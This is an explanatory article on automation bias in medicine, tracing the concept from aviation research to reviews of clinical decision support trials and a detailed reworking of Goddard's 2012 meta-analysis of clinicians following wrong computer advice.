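# Automation bias in health care: what the early research on clinical decision tools found about over-reliance

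## What automation bias is and where the idea came from

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits named it in the 1990s. Researchers have since looked for it in process control, military command and medicine, where a machine gives advice and a person remains responsible for the outcome. In health care, that person is usually a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and the machine is a clinical decision support system, or decision tool, which is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or an interpretation for a particular patient.

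Clinical decision tools are right most of the time, so clinicians who rely on them usually do well. Reliance becomes a problem when the tool is wrong and the clinician could have noticed but did not check. In the 1990s, medical researchers began testing how often this happens and how much harm it does, using programs much simpler than today's AI systems.

### The terms

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, contains a definition that later writers still quote. It applied the term to the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A person who follows a correct tool without checking it still gets the right answer, and gets it faster, so the bias is visible only when the tool is wrong. Anyone who wants to measure it must therefore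 plant wrong outputs in a test or wait for real ones.

A commission error is following wrong advice from a tool. Suppose a patient's tremor distorts an electrocardiogram, and the machine prints "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm) above the tracing. The doctor reads the label but not the tracing, and starts a blood thinner the patient does not need. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might miss a small cancer on a mammogram because the software marked nothing, though she would have found it if she had searched the image on her own.

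Both errors presuppose that the person had other evidence to consult. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats this as part of the concept, so a person who followed the machine when no available evidence contradicted it made a mistake but did not show a bias. For example, a doctor who accepts a wrong dose does not show automation bias if neither the chart nor the reference book could have exposed the error. The paper calls it weak automation bias when people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they see it and defer to the machine anyway. An error count alone cannot separate the two, because the wrong prescription looks the same in both cases.

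Automation complacency means monitoring a tool too little because it is usually right, typically while busy with other tasks. For example, a pharmacist might answer the telephone all morning while software screens the prescriptions, having stopped glancing at them after months without a fault. The pharmacist is complacent even on a day when nothing goes wrong, because complacency describes how a person monitors the tool. It can lead to an omission error. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and observed that the two had long been studied separately. They described complacency as occurring when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

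Over-reliance means accepting a tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the advice when it is right. For example, a prescriber who has dismissed many pointless warnings may also dismiss one about a dangerous drug interaction. Older writing on automation calls under-reliance "disuse". Jovchevski and colleagues note that, of the studies they read that explain automation bias by excessive trust, only one mentions disuse. This omission matters because a measure that makes clinicians more suspicious of a tool may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

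### The decision tools of the period

Most of the early clinical research concerned tools of four sorts, and they put the clinician in quite different positions.

Diagnostic programs are the oldest clinical decision tools. In Leeds, around 1970, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built one for acute abdominal pain. A clinician recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a standard form, and the program compared them with data from earlier patients. It then used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate how likely appendicitis and a few other causes were. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which grew out of work at the University of Pittsburgh, and Iliad, from the University of Utah, covered a much wider range of diseases in internal medicine. The doctor typed in findings and received a ranked list of diseases to consider. Using these programs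 took time and effort, so doctors got advice only when they chose to seek it.

Doctors receive computer readings of electrocardiograms without asking for them. The machine records the heart's electrical activity, measures the waves and the intervals between them, applies a set of rules and prints an interpretation at the top of the page. A doctor therefore tends to see the interpretation before the tracing or together with it. Because both are on the same page, a doctor who can read the tracing can check the interpretation against it.

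Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image for a human reader. The American regulator approved the first commercial system for mammography in 1998. Its makers intended the radiologist to read the images unaided first, then call up the marks and look again at those places. Under this procedure, the radiologist should not dismiss a suspicious finding because the software left it unmarked. Cancers are rare among women who come for screening, so nearly all the marks fall on healthy tissue, and radiologists learn to dismiss most of them.

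Computerised order entry is a system in which clinicians enter prescriptions and test orders, often with automatic warnings, typically about allergies, drug interactions, duplicate orders and doses outside the usual range. These warnings interrupt a task the clinician is already carrying out. A missing warning can also mislead, because a prescriber who is used to warnings may assume that the computer has checked the order and found it safe, even if the system never included the relevant rule.

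### The warnings from aviation

Aviation researchers had described most of these problems before the tools were common in hospitals. In a June 1980 memorandum, *Flight-Deck Automation*, the psychologist Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center argued that engineers could by then automate almost any function in an airliner's cockpit, but still had to work out which ones they should automate. They suspected that cockpits were already too automated.

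They saw benefits in automation. They judged that the ground proximity warning system, which sounds when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, had dramatically reduced such accidents since Congress made it compulsory in 1974, despite false alarms that pilots hated. They based their case against unlimited automation on accidents, several of which fit the later terminology of automation bias fairly well.

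In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending, and they flew it into the ground on a clear night with working instruments. This is close to complacency, although an altitude chime did sound and can be heard on the cockpit recording. At Denver, a false stall warning during take-off led another crew to abort, although airspeed and attitude were normal, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. This resembles a commission error, but Wiener and Curry thought that the pilots, with a split second to decide, had little choice but to believe the warning. A third crew showed under-reliance when they came in to land 61 knots too fast, ignored three correct alerts and overran the runway.

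In a letter included in the memorandum, an airline training manager wrote that good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on a highly automated aircraft showed "inactivity or complacency" when they moved back to an older type. His airline had doubled part of their training to deal with the problem. Two of the questions that Wiener and Curry left for future research remain relevant. They suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be more dangerous than equipment that often fails, because it seems highly reliable and leaves the operator unprepared when it fails. They also asked whether the logic of the "smart" alarm systems then under discussion would become too complex for crews to check, and so lead to over-reliance.

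The evidence is a collection of cases. It shows that such accidents can happen and gives some idea of how, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, and Wiener and Curry cautioned that each summary compressed a complicated chain of causes. The paper reached more readers in October 1980, when the journal *Ergonomics* printed it. In that version's abstract, they named air traffic control and nuclear power as the fields to which the lessons might also apply.

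Three years later Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, turned the worry into a general argument. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she described how designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators to watch the machine and do the tasks that the designers could not automate. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and operators who no longer do the work by hand lose the skill they need to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge concluded that operators of an automated plant may need more training than those of a manual one. She also raised a problem that applies directly to advice from computers, which is that if a computer is used because it decides better or faster than a person, the person who is supposed to check its decisions may have no good way to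 do so. Her paper, too, was theoretical, and she did not measure how often people accept a wrong output.

### The electronic checklist study

Measurement of automation bias began with a study of cockpit checklists. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had crews deal with an engine shutdown during a simulated flight. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used one of two electronic versions. The researchers also compared crews who carried out steps from memory with crews who worked from the list. They concluded that a checklist that encourages crews to rely on its own indication of the aircraft's state instead of the instruments discourages them from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors.

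Later writers usually cite this study for one pair of percentages. In the version that Jovchevski and colleagues give, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied, compared with 25% of those with the traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages, but for pilots who shut down "an engine", not necessarily the wrong one. The abstract of the 1992 paper contains neither percentage. The direction of the result agrees with the paper's own conclusion, and there is no reason to doubt it. The exact figures are less certain because they come here from retellings that differ on what the pilots did. Without the number of crews, they are also weak evidence of the size of the effect.

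### The experiments of Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues

Kathleen Mosier continued this work through the 1990s with Linda Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. The phrase "automation bias" appears in the title of a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Two years later, the group still described the phenomenon as recently documented.

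For the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials, fly simulated routes with planted failures. In some cases the pilots could miss a problem because the automation had not announced it (an omission error), and in others they could act on a false indication. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the less experienced ones. Aviation Today also mentions a study in which nearly all the pilots acted on a false message about an engine.

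Pilots who always fly with automation cannot show what they would have noticed without it, so the group gave students a simpler task. The result was the clearest experiment of the series. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates worked at a screen with four panels. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and other buttons when any of four gauges went into the red. For half of the students, an automated aid in the fourth panel announced each event and gave instructions. The other half relied on the map and gauges alone.

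The eight short flights included 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, gave no instruction on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always right, so the correct response was always on the screen.

| Events | Number of events | Correct responses with the aid (average) | Correct responses without the aid (average) |
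|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first and last rows are Skitka's own figures, and the middle two come from subtracting her error counts from the totals. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

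The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it gave about eleven more correct responses where it was right, a little over two fewer where it was silent, and nearly four fewer where it was wrong, for a net gain of five. These totals support a more mixed verdict than that of a writer in Aviation Today, who thought the gap in performance should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The verdict also depends heavily on how serious the missed events are. If the twelve events on which the aid failed had been engine fires and the other 88 routine radio calls, the aid would not have been worth using.

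There is little evidence that the aided students were sensibly saving their attention for the joystick because the aid would catch most events. Their tracking was not measurably better than the other group's, and they did not report working less hard. They also underestimated the aid, which announced 94% of the events that called for a response, while they put the figure at about 81%. However, the participants were students fulfilling a course requirement, their only training was a briefing and two practice runs, and nothing was at stake when they missed a gauge.

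In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether working with a colleague would reduce errors. She had 48 students fly alone and 96 in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong prompts. The average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and neither a second crew member nor an on-screen reminder to "verify" each instruction made a detectable difference to either. Students who had heard an explanation of the two kinds of error beforehand obeyed fewer wrong prompts than those given the standard briefing (2.59 against 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events. Only telling students that they must check every instruction did not reliably improve their performance.

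Skitka's report mentions medical diagnosis, along with nuclear power, as a field in which automation was spreading, but its findings don't transfer directly to medicine. In her flight simulator the gauges were always right, so a student who checked them knew at once when the aid was wrong. A radiologist who looks again at a faint shadow has no such reference. She must weigh the software's judgement against her own, and sometimes she will be right to defer to it. Experiments with clinicians had to account for this, and the cockpit results could only suggest what researchers should look for.

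### The order of events in medicine

In the 1980s medicine had the general warnings about automation and a few field trials of decision tools such as de Dombal's program. The researchers who ran those trials wanted to know whether doctors diagnosed better with the tool than without it, but did not set out to measure what happened when the tool was wrong. Controlled studies relevant to the effects of wrong advice began in the 1990s, before "automation bias" was an established term, and their authors often described the same behaviour in other words.

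Reviews of the evidence came in a similar order. A systematic review examines existing studies on a question. The reviewers decide in advance which databases to search and what rules to use for including papers, so that others can see why each study was included or excluded. A meta-analysis also combines the studies' numerical results into a single estimate, which makes sense only if the studies measured roughly the same thing. Researchers who systematically reviewed decision tools in the 1990s and 2000s asked whether the tools improved care. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias across all fields in 2010, and the first systematic review of over-reliance in health care followed in 2011–12. Almost all the studies it relied on were published between 1993 and 2009.

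## The reviews of the 1990s and 2000s asked whether decision tools helped

By the early 1990s, researchers had run a few dozen controlled trials of clinical decision tools. R. Brian Haynes of McMaster University in Canada and a changing group of colleagues reviewed such trials three times in eleven years. Each time they asked whether clinicians with a tool performed better than those without one, and whether their patients did better.

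In these reviews, "practitioner performance" means what the clinician did, such as ordering a recommended test, giving a vaccine or choosing a dose that brought a drug to the right level in the blood. "Patient outcomes" means what happened to the patient afterwards, such as blood pressure, complications, days in hospital or death.

### Four reviews with similar results

Johnston, Langton and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of Computer-based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Clinician Performance*, searched the literature from 1974 onwards, examined 793 references and kept 28 controlled trials. Hunt, Haynes and colleagues (1998), in *Effects of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Physician Performance*, extended the search to 1998. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, extended it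 to September 2004 and included 100 trials with more than 92,000 patients.

| Review | Trials published up to | Trials | Better practitioner performance | Better patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | 1992 | 28 | 15 of 24 trials that measured it | 3 of 10 |
| Hunt and colleagues | 1998 | 68 | 43 of 65 | 6 of 14 |
| Garg and colleagues | 2004 | 100 | 62 of 97 | 7 of 52 |

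In all three reviews, about two-thirds of the trials showed better performance. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each review included most of the trials from the one before. Garg and colleagues reassessed the older trials under tighter rules, and many more of the trials in their review had measured patient outcomes, so the drop in the last column does not mean that the tools got worse.

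*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005), by Kensaku Kawamoto and colleagues at Duke University, reviewed 70 randomised trials published up to 2003, including some of paper-based systems. The systems improved clinical practice in 68% of the trials. The reviewers mainly wanted to know what the successful systems had in common. The strongest predictor of success was giving clinicians advice automatically, as part of their normal work.

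Garg and colleagues also found that tools that prompted the clinician succeeded more often, in 73% of trials compared with 47% for tools that the clinician had to start. Reminders for preventive care did best, succeeding in 16 of 21 trials. Diagnostic programs did worst, succeeding in 4 of 10, and none of the five diagnostic trials that measured patient outcomes showed an improvement. These results made automatic prompts attractive to designers, but a prompt that makes clinicians more likely to follow correct advice may also make them more likely to follow wrong advice, a possibility that neither review tested.

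Trials were more often successful when the people who had built the tool also tested it (74%) than when outsiders did (28%). Developers may have given their own tools better technical support and promoted them harder among the staff. Garg and colleagues also listed biased assessment and selective publication as possible explanations. Only 18 trials were known to have independent authors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

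### Counting positive trials

The trials in these reviews ranged from warfarin dosing to reminders about cervical smears, and Garg and colleagues decided that they differed too much for a meta-analysis. Instead, they counted a tool as successful if it produced statistically significant improvements in at least half of the outcomes measured. (By convention, a difference is significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the tool had no effect.) They then reported the share of trials in which the tool succeeded, a method called vote counting.

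Vote counting is easy to follow and works when the trials have little in common, but the final percentage doesn't reflect how large the benefits were or how many patients were studied. In one trial of a heparin-dosing program with 51 patients, six of the 26 in the usual-care group had an adverse heart or clotting event, compared with none of the 25 in the computer group. That trial counts as one success, and so does a ten-hospital trial of a program that helped emergency doctors decide whether a patient's chest pain came from the heart.

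A trial with too few patients will also probably miss a tool's real benefit, and reviewers then have to count it as finding none. Garg and colleagues warned that most of the trials they reviewed were too small to detect clinically important improvements in patient outcomes. Finding improvement in only seven of 52 trials is therefore poor evidence that the tools failed to help patients.

The most serious problem for studying over-reliance is that a "no" can mean either that nothing changed or that things got worse. A "yes" can also hide harm, since a tool that significantly improved three outcomes and worsened three others would still pass. Garg and colleagues defended scoring only improvements by saying that tools rarely worsened an outcome. They had read the trials, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but a trial too small to detect a benefit to patients is also too small to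 detect a harm of the same size.

### What the reviews did not record

None of the four reviews reported how many decisions became worse because a clinician followed wrong advice. Their main results are counts of trials in which the tool helped. Garg and colleagues also stated that they did not evaluate whether the tools' algorithms or recommendations were appropriate, so readers cannot work out from their data how often the advice was wrong or how often clinicians followed wrong advice.

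Some trials could not detect over-reliance because they counted following the tool's advice as success. Garg and colleagues covered five trials of systems that advised on prescribing many different drugs, and four of these measured performance by whether clinicians followed the recommendations. By that measure, a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation performed well. The recommendations mostly came from expert opinion or clinical guidelines, so following them was probably good for patients in most cases. Garg and colleagues conceded that some tools might have promoted ineffective treatments or used faulty dosing models, though they thought this an unlikely reason for the lack of effect on patients.

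They also excluded software for image analysis, including computer-aided detection. Studies of computer-aided detection later produced some of the best evidence on wrong advice.

Better outcome measures would not have solved the problem entirely, because an ordinary trial compares averages. Suppose that doctors working alone diagnose 70% of patients correctly, a tool is right for 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If the doctors always follow the tool, then among 1,000 patients it will correct 240 wrong diagnoses and replace 140 right ones with wrong ones. The trial will show a clear success, with 800 correct diagnoses with the tool and 700 without it. But the researchers cannot identify the 140 patients whose doctors would have been right alone, because each patient was in only one group and nobody knows what the doctor would have decided in the other.

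To count both the errors that advice corrects and the errors it causes, researchers have to record the clinician's answer to the same case before and after the advice. Kate Goddard (2012) did this with 26 British general practitioners for her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. After seeing advice that was right 70% of the time, they changed 13.1% of their answers from wrong to right and 5.2% from right to wrong. A trial that compared averages would have shown only the net gain of about eight percentage points. The doctors were answering written scenarios, so the results show that a net gain can hide this many new errors, but not how many it hides on a hospital ward.

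### ACORN and other early signs of trouble

A few of the early trials did find problems. One of the most instructive was the trial of ACORN, short for "Admit to the CCU [coronary care unit] OR Not". Jeremy Wyatt, who later supervised Goddard's thesis, wrote up the field trial in 1989. *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, an online register of medical AI systems from the mid-1990s, describes the program and what happened to it.

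ACORN combined if-then rules with Bayesian probabilities. Its developers built it to help senior nurses in the emergency department of Westminster Hospital in London manage patients with chest pain. Audits had shown that staff mistakenly sent home 38% of the patients who came in with acute ischaemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle. The others waited a median of 115 minutes for admission to the coronary care unit.

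In 1987 the researchers ran a randomised trial with 150 patients. The share of heart patients whom staff missed fell to 20% both with ACORN and in the control group. The register lists two possible reasons. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew that researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Nurses may also have applied what they had learned from ACORN to patients in the control group (carry-over). If so, the program may have helped both groups, and the comparison would have hidden the benefit.

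The trial also revealed "significant problems" with ACORN, and the developers revised it. The register does not describe the problems. The new version seemed to shorten the median time to admission by 20 minutes, but the study that measured this had no control group. ACORN stayed in routine use until 1990. That year, its 15 users said they consulted it for 77% of eligible patients, but patient records showed clear evidence of use for only 23%. Some nurses may have used it without this appearing in the records, so the true figure is probably between the two.

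Staff still missed a fifth of the heart patients in the ACORN group, but this does not demonstrate automation bias. The misses could have happened in at least three ways. The nurses may have followed wrong advice from ACORN (over-reliance), rejected right advice (under-reliance), or not consulted it. The published rate does not separate these cases. Because use was low in later years, neglect of the tool is at least as plausible as excessive trust.

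Almost none of this appears in the review literature. Garg and colleagues listed the 1989 paper in their table of diagnostic systems with three outcomes: how long patients waited for a doctor, how long they waited for transfer to the coronary care unit and how long they spent in the emergency department. They entered "No" in the column for improved performance. The table omits the missed diagnoses, the improvement in both groups and the problems with the program.

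Garg and colleagues cautioned that a tool can have unanticipated effects on patient care, citing a 1982 trial of a warfarin-dosing program. They also raised the concern that clinicians may come to depend on tools and lose some of their ability to decide for themselves, citing a 1991 trial of reminders about influenza vaccination. The tables record both trials as successes, with a "Yes" for practitioner performance, so the totals don't show that either trial raised a concern.

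Wyatt and the statistician David Spiegelhalter had by then drawn general advice from the difficulties of such trials. In *Field trials of medical decision-aids* (1991), they argued that only clinical trials could show what a tool did in practice, but that developers seldom ran them before releasing a tool. They told researchers to correct for biases introduced by the trial itself as well as those from the tool.

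Fifteen years later, judging by *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006), most specialists still explained disappointing trials by saying that clinicians had not used the tool or had not been persuaded by it. Liu and colleagues asked why a third of the tools in Garg's review had failed to change clinical practice. (They called all 100 trials randomised, but only 88 were.) They suggested that clinicians might not have used the tool, might have received its output too late, might have found it incomprehensible or unconvincing, might have been unable to act on it, or might already have been performing as well as they could. They mentioned poor accuracy as a reason for clinicians to remain unconvinced. They did not include belief in wrong advice among these explanations, although elsewhere they predicted that some tools would cause medical errors as use spread, and told clinicians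 not to follow the tools unthinkingly.

### The same question for machine-learning tools

The tools in these reviews mostly used rules and formulas that people had written, while machine-learning tools derive patterns from large numbers of past cases. In *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021) searched for studies published between January 2010 and May 2019 in which doctors made diagnoses with and without a machine-learning tool. They also looked at how much researchers had studied the way doctors used these tools.

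They found 37 studies, all of medical images, with a median of only four participating clinicians. Of the 107 results tested for statistical significance, 54 were increases, four were decreases and 49 showed no clear change. Two of the increases were longer reading times and two of the decreases were shorter ones, so an increase was not always an improvement. Only one significant result was a fall in sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the doctors correctly called diseased), and only one was a fall in specificity (the share of healthy cases that they correctly called healthy).

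Six studies resembled ordinary clinical work, with a realistic mix of patients and the usual clinical information, and 16 of their 20 results showed no difference. These results are a better guide to practice than the overall count, because in half of all the studies at least 44% of the test cases had the disease, far more than a doctor would see in screening.

The clearest effect was that doctors agreed with one another more often when they used a tool. This is hard to interpret without knowing who was right, because doctors who all follow the same output will agree more even if it is wrong.

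The studies contained little that could have settled the matter. Researchers trained the doctors on the tool beforehand in 13 of the 37 studies and reported feedback from them in four. Vasey and colleagues summarised overall measures such as accuracy and did not count the individual diagnoses that changed from right to wrong, so their review, much like the earlier ones, could miss errors that the tools introduced. It does contain some evidence that doctors do not simply obey, because they overrode at least some of the tool's recommendations in every study with the relevant information, except one unclear case. The doctor and tool together scored higher than the tool alone on 45 of 75 results and lower on 25, though the researchers tested only three of the 75 for statistical significance.

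## The systematic reviews of over-reliance

Haynes, Garg and the other reviewers of decision-tool trials could not tell how often wrong advice had misled clinicians, because the trials seldom recorded it. For her thesis at City University London, Kate Goddard looked for studies that did. She published the results with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, who had earlier written up the ACORN trial. Their article, *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, appeared online in June 2011 and in print in 2012. They had found no earlier systematic review of the subject in health care.

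Wyatt had been interested in the problem since at least 2006, when he, Coiera and Westbrook listed "automation bias" as a keyword of their review *The Safety and Quality of Decision Support Systems*. Enrico Coiera later co-wrote the second systematic review of over-reliance, so the two systematic reviews came from people who already knew each other's work.

### From 13,821 records to 74 studies

Goddard describes the method most fully in her thesis. Between September 2009 and January 2010 she searched five databases covering medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and science in general. She set no limit on dates but accepted only papers in English.

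She ran two kinds of search. The narrower one combined terms for automation and decision support with phrases such as "automation bias", "complacency" and "over reliance", and returned 1,499 records. The broader one combined the same technical terms with terms for human behaviour and for errors or task performance, and returned 12,322. She needed the broader search because medical researchers often used other names for over-reliance.

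Goddard included only studies that showed how people used a tool's output. Eligible studies measured how often people agreed with wrong advice, how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one, or how their accuracy changed as the tool became less accurate. She excluded studies that reported only final outcomes, such as patients' health, and studies that compared a person with a tool instead of observing a person using one. Many of the trials in Garg's review would have been ineligible, so the two reviews draw on largely different evidence.

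Screening by title and abstract reduced the 13,821 records to 467. Goddard read 119 papers in full and included 74 studies. Of these, 64 came from the databases, nine from the reference lists of other papers, and one, Wyatt's own report on ACORN, from personal correspondence.

A second reader checked the selection on a sample of 100 abstracts. The first reader had accepted 13, and the second accepted the same 13 and four more. They therefore agreed on 96 of the 100, although the thesis reports raw agreement of 87%. Its kappa of 0.84, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), is correct. This is reassuring, although the sample was a small part of the 13,821 records.

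| Field | 1993–96 | 1997–2000 | 2001–04 | 2005–09 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided detection | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Other health care | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Aviation | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 27 |
| Other fields | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| All | 11 | 14 | 23 | 26 | 74 |

These totals come from adding up the cells of the table in Goddard's thesis. Her printed totals for "other health care" and aviation are each one too low, so her columns add up to 72 instead of 74. The table also has no row for 1989, the year of the ACORN paper. These discrepancies don't change the general picture that 31 of the 74 studies came from health care and nearly as many from aviation.

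Computer-aided detection was the most common subject among the health care studies, followed by computer readings of electrocardiograms. Only two studies concerned general diagnostic programs such as QMR and Iliad.

### What the 74 studies had in common

Goddard called automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", but she also concluded that few studies had deliberately tested how inaccurate advice affects a user's decision. Many researchers had noticed the effect while studying something else, which limits how strongly their findings support her first claim.

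The results for computer-aided detection were mixed. In four studies, readers who used inaccurate software missed more disease and raised more false alarms. In another four, they found more disease but also raised more false alarms. Three studies found no automation bias, although their designs could have detected it. In one of these, Moberg (2001), the software's false marks were mostly in places that human readers would not have suspected, so readers found them easy to dismiss.

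Results from aviation varied at least as much. Skitka's students made more commission errors than omission errors. In a 1997 flight study by Mosier and colleagues, 55% of responses were omission errors where such errors were possible, and there were no commission errors. A single "rate of automation bias" for all tools and tasks would mean little.

Goddard also noted that health care researchers had hardly ever reported how reliable their tools were. Reliability may affect how closely people check a tool's output, as Wiener and Curry had suspected in aviation, so an error rate measured with one tool can't be applied to a tool with a different reliability.

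### How the pooled figure arises

Goddard judged four health care studies similar enough for a meta-analysis. Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009) gave doctors electrocardiograms with or without a computer reading, and Sowan (2006) asked nurses to find medication errors with computer-generated or handwritten orders. The table gives the number of wrong decisions in each group.

| Study | Wrong with wrong advice | Wrong without the tool | Risk ratio | Difference (percentage points) | Weight |
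|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 | 17 | 43.4% |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 | 15 | 9.8% |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 | 13 | 12.8% |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 | 8 | 34.0% |

The risk ratio is the error rate with wrong advice divided by the error rate without the tool. A ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference. In Hillson's study, the rates were 87.3% and 70.2%, which gives a ratio of 1.24.

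Averaging the four ratios takes three steps. The first is to take the natural logarithm of each ratio, so that a doubling and a halving of risk are equally far from no effect. The logarithm of Hillson's ratio is 0.218.

The second step is to give each study a weight according to its precision. Suppose that *a* of *n* decisions were wrong with the advice, and *c* of *m* were wrong without the tool. The variance of the log ratio is then approximately:

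1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*c* − 1/*m*

The variance for Hillson's study is 1/55 − 1/63 + 1/40 − 1/57, or about 0.0098. Its weight is 1 divided by the variance, or about 102. The other weights are 23 for Southern, 30 for Sowan and 80 for Tsai. The total is 236, so Hillson's study accounts for 43% of the weight.

The third step is to take the weighted average of the four logarithms, 0.234, and convert it back into a ratio, 1.26. The standard error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of 236, or 0.065. Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average and converting back into ratios gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.44.

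Goddard used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study. The four ratios differed no more than chance could explain, so the model made no adjustment. With only four studies, however, the test for such differences would detect only large ones.

Hillson's study has the greatest weight because its error rates are high, even though it has the fewest decisions (120, against 360 in Tsai's). When 70% of doctors are wrong without advice, the ratio cannot exceed 1.43, even if every doctor given wrong advice makes an error. A ratio with so little room to move has a small variance, so the formula gives it more weight. The average therefore depends most on the study in which wrong advice could raise the ratio least.

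### What a 26% increase means

Across the four studies, clinicians who received wrong advice from the tool made 231 wrong decisions out of 427 (54%), while those without the tool made 172 out of 407 (42%). Wrong advice added about 12 errors per 100 decisions. Pooling the four differences instead of the four ratios also gives about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 19.

For every 54 wrong decisions in the group with wrong advice, clinicians working on their own made about 42, so most of the errors would have happened anyway and only 12 were extra. A doctor who agrees with a wrong computer reading has not necessarily followed it, because the same tracing may mislead both. Goddard recognised this problem and considered switches from a right answer to a wrong one a clearer measure. These switches made up 6–11% of cases in the four studies that recorded them.

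The 26% is the relative increase in errors when the advice is wrong. It is not the share of clinicians who follow wrong advice, nor the increase in errors across all of a tool's users. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and this causes 12 extra errors. If the tool prevents more than 12 errors in the other 900 cases, clinicians will make fewer errors with it than without it.

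The control groups' error rate of 42% also makes the result hard to apply to routine work. Goddard cites a general human error rate of 0.5–1% for ordinary tasks, so the cases in these four studies were exceptionally difficult. On a task that clinicians get wrong 5% of the time, a 26% relative increase would raise the error rate to 6.3%, but an increase of 12 percentage points would raise it to 17%. The four studies cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because even the easiest had an unaided error rate of 26%.

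### How well the figure stands up

The pooled figure mostly reflects electrocardiogram studies, which make up three of the four studies and carry 87% of the weight. The fourth, Sowan's, fits the group poorly because it compared two formats for a medication order. The nurses were looking for mistakes in how someone had given a drug, and the order itself was not necessarily wrong. Leaving this study out barely changes the result, since the other three still give a ratio of 1.26, with an interval of 1.10 to 1.44, but the figure then covers no tools other than those for electrocardiograms.

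The figures for Southern's study are also inconsistent. Goddard describes 56 residents (doctors in specialist training) who saw a wrong computer reading and 49 who saw none, but the meta-analysis has 112 and 98 decisions, exactly twice as many. Most likely, each resident appears twice, once for reading the electrocardiogram and once for recommending treatment. Counting each resident once at the same error rates lowers the pooled ratio only to 1.25. The treatment decisions alone suggest a larger effect, since 17 of the 56 residents who saw the wrong reading recommended urgent treatment to reopen a blocked artery, compared with 5 of the 49 who saw none.

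The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats every decision as independent, but Tsai's 360 decisions came from only 30 physicians. A careless or inexperienced physician will tend to make several errors, and a misleading tracing will lead several physicians into error. The exact correction depends on how each study assigned its cases. If the decisions contained only half as much information as the formula assumes, the interval would widen to about 1.05 to 1.51, which would still narrowly exclude 1.

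How Goddard chose the four studies matters more. She introduces them as papers that found lower accuracy with wrong advice, then explains that she pooled them because they had similar methods and high quality scores. If she chose them partly for their results, the average will be too high. She also mentions a study of antibody identification in which people performed better with the tool even when its advice was inappropriate. She did not include it in the four, perhaps for good methodological reasons, but it shows that contrary results existed.

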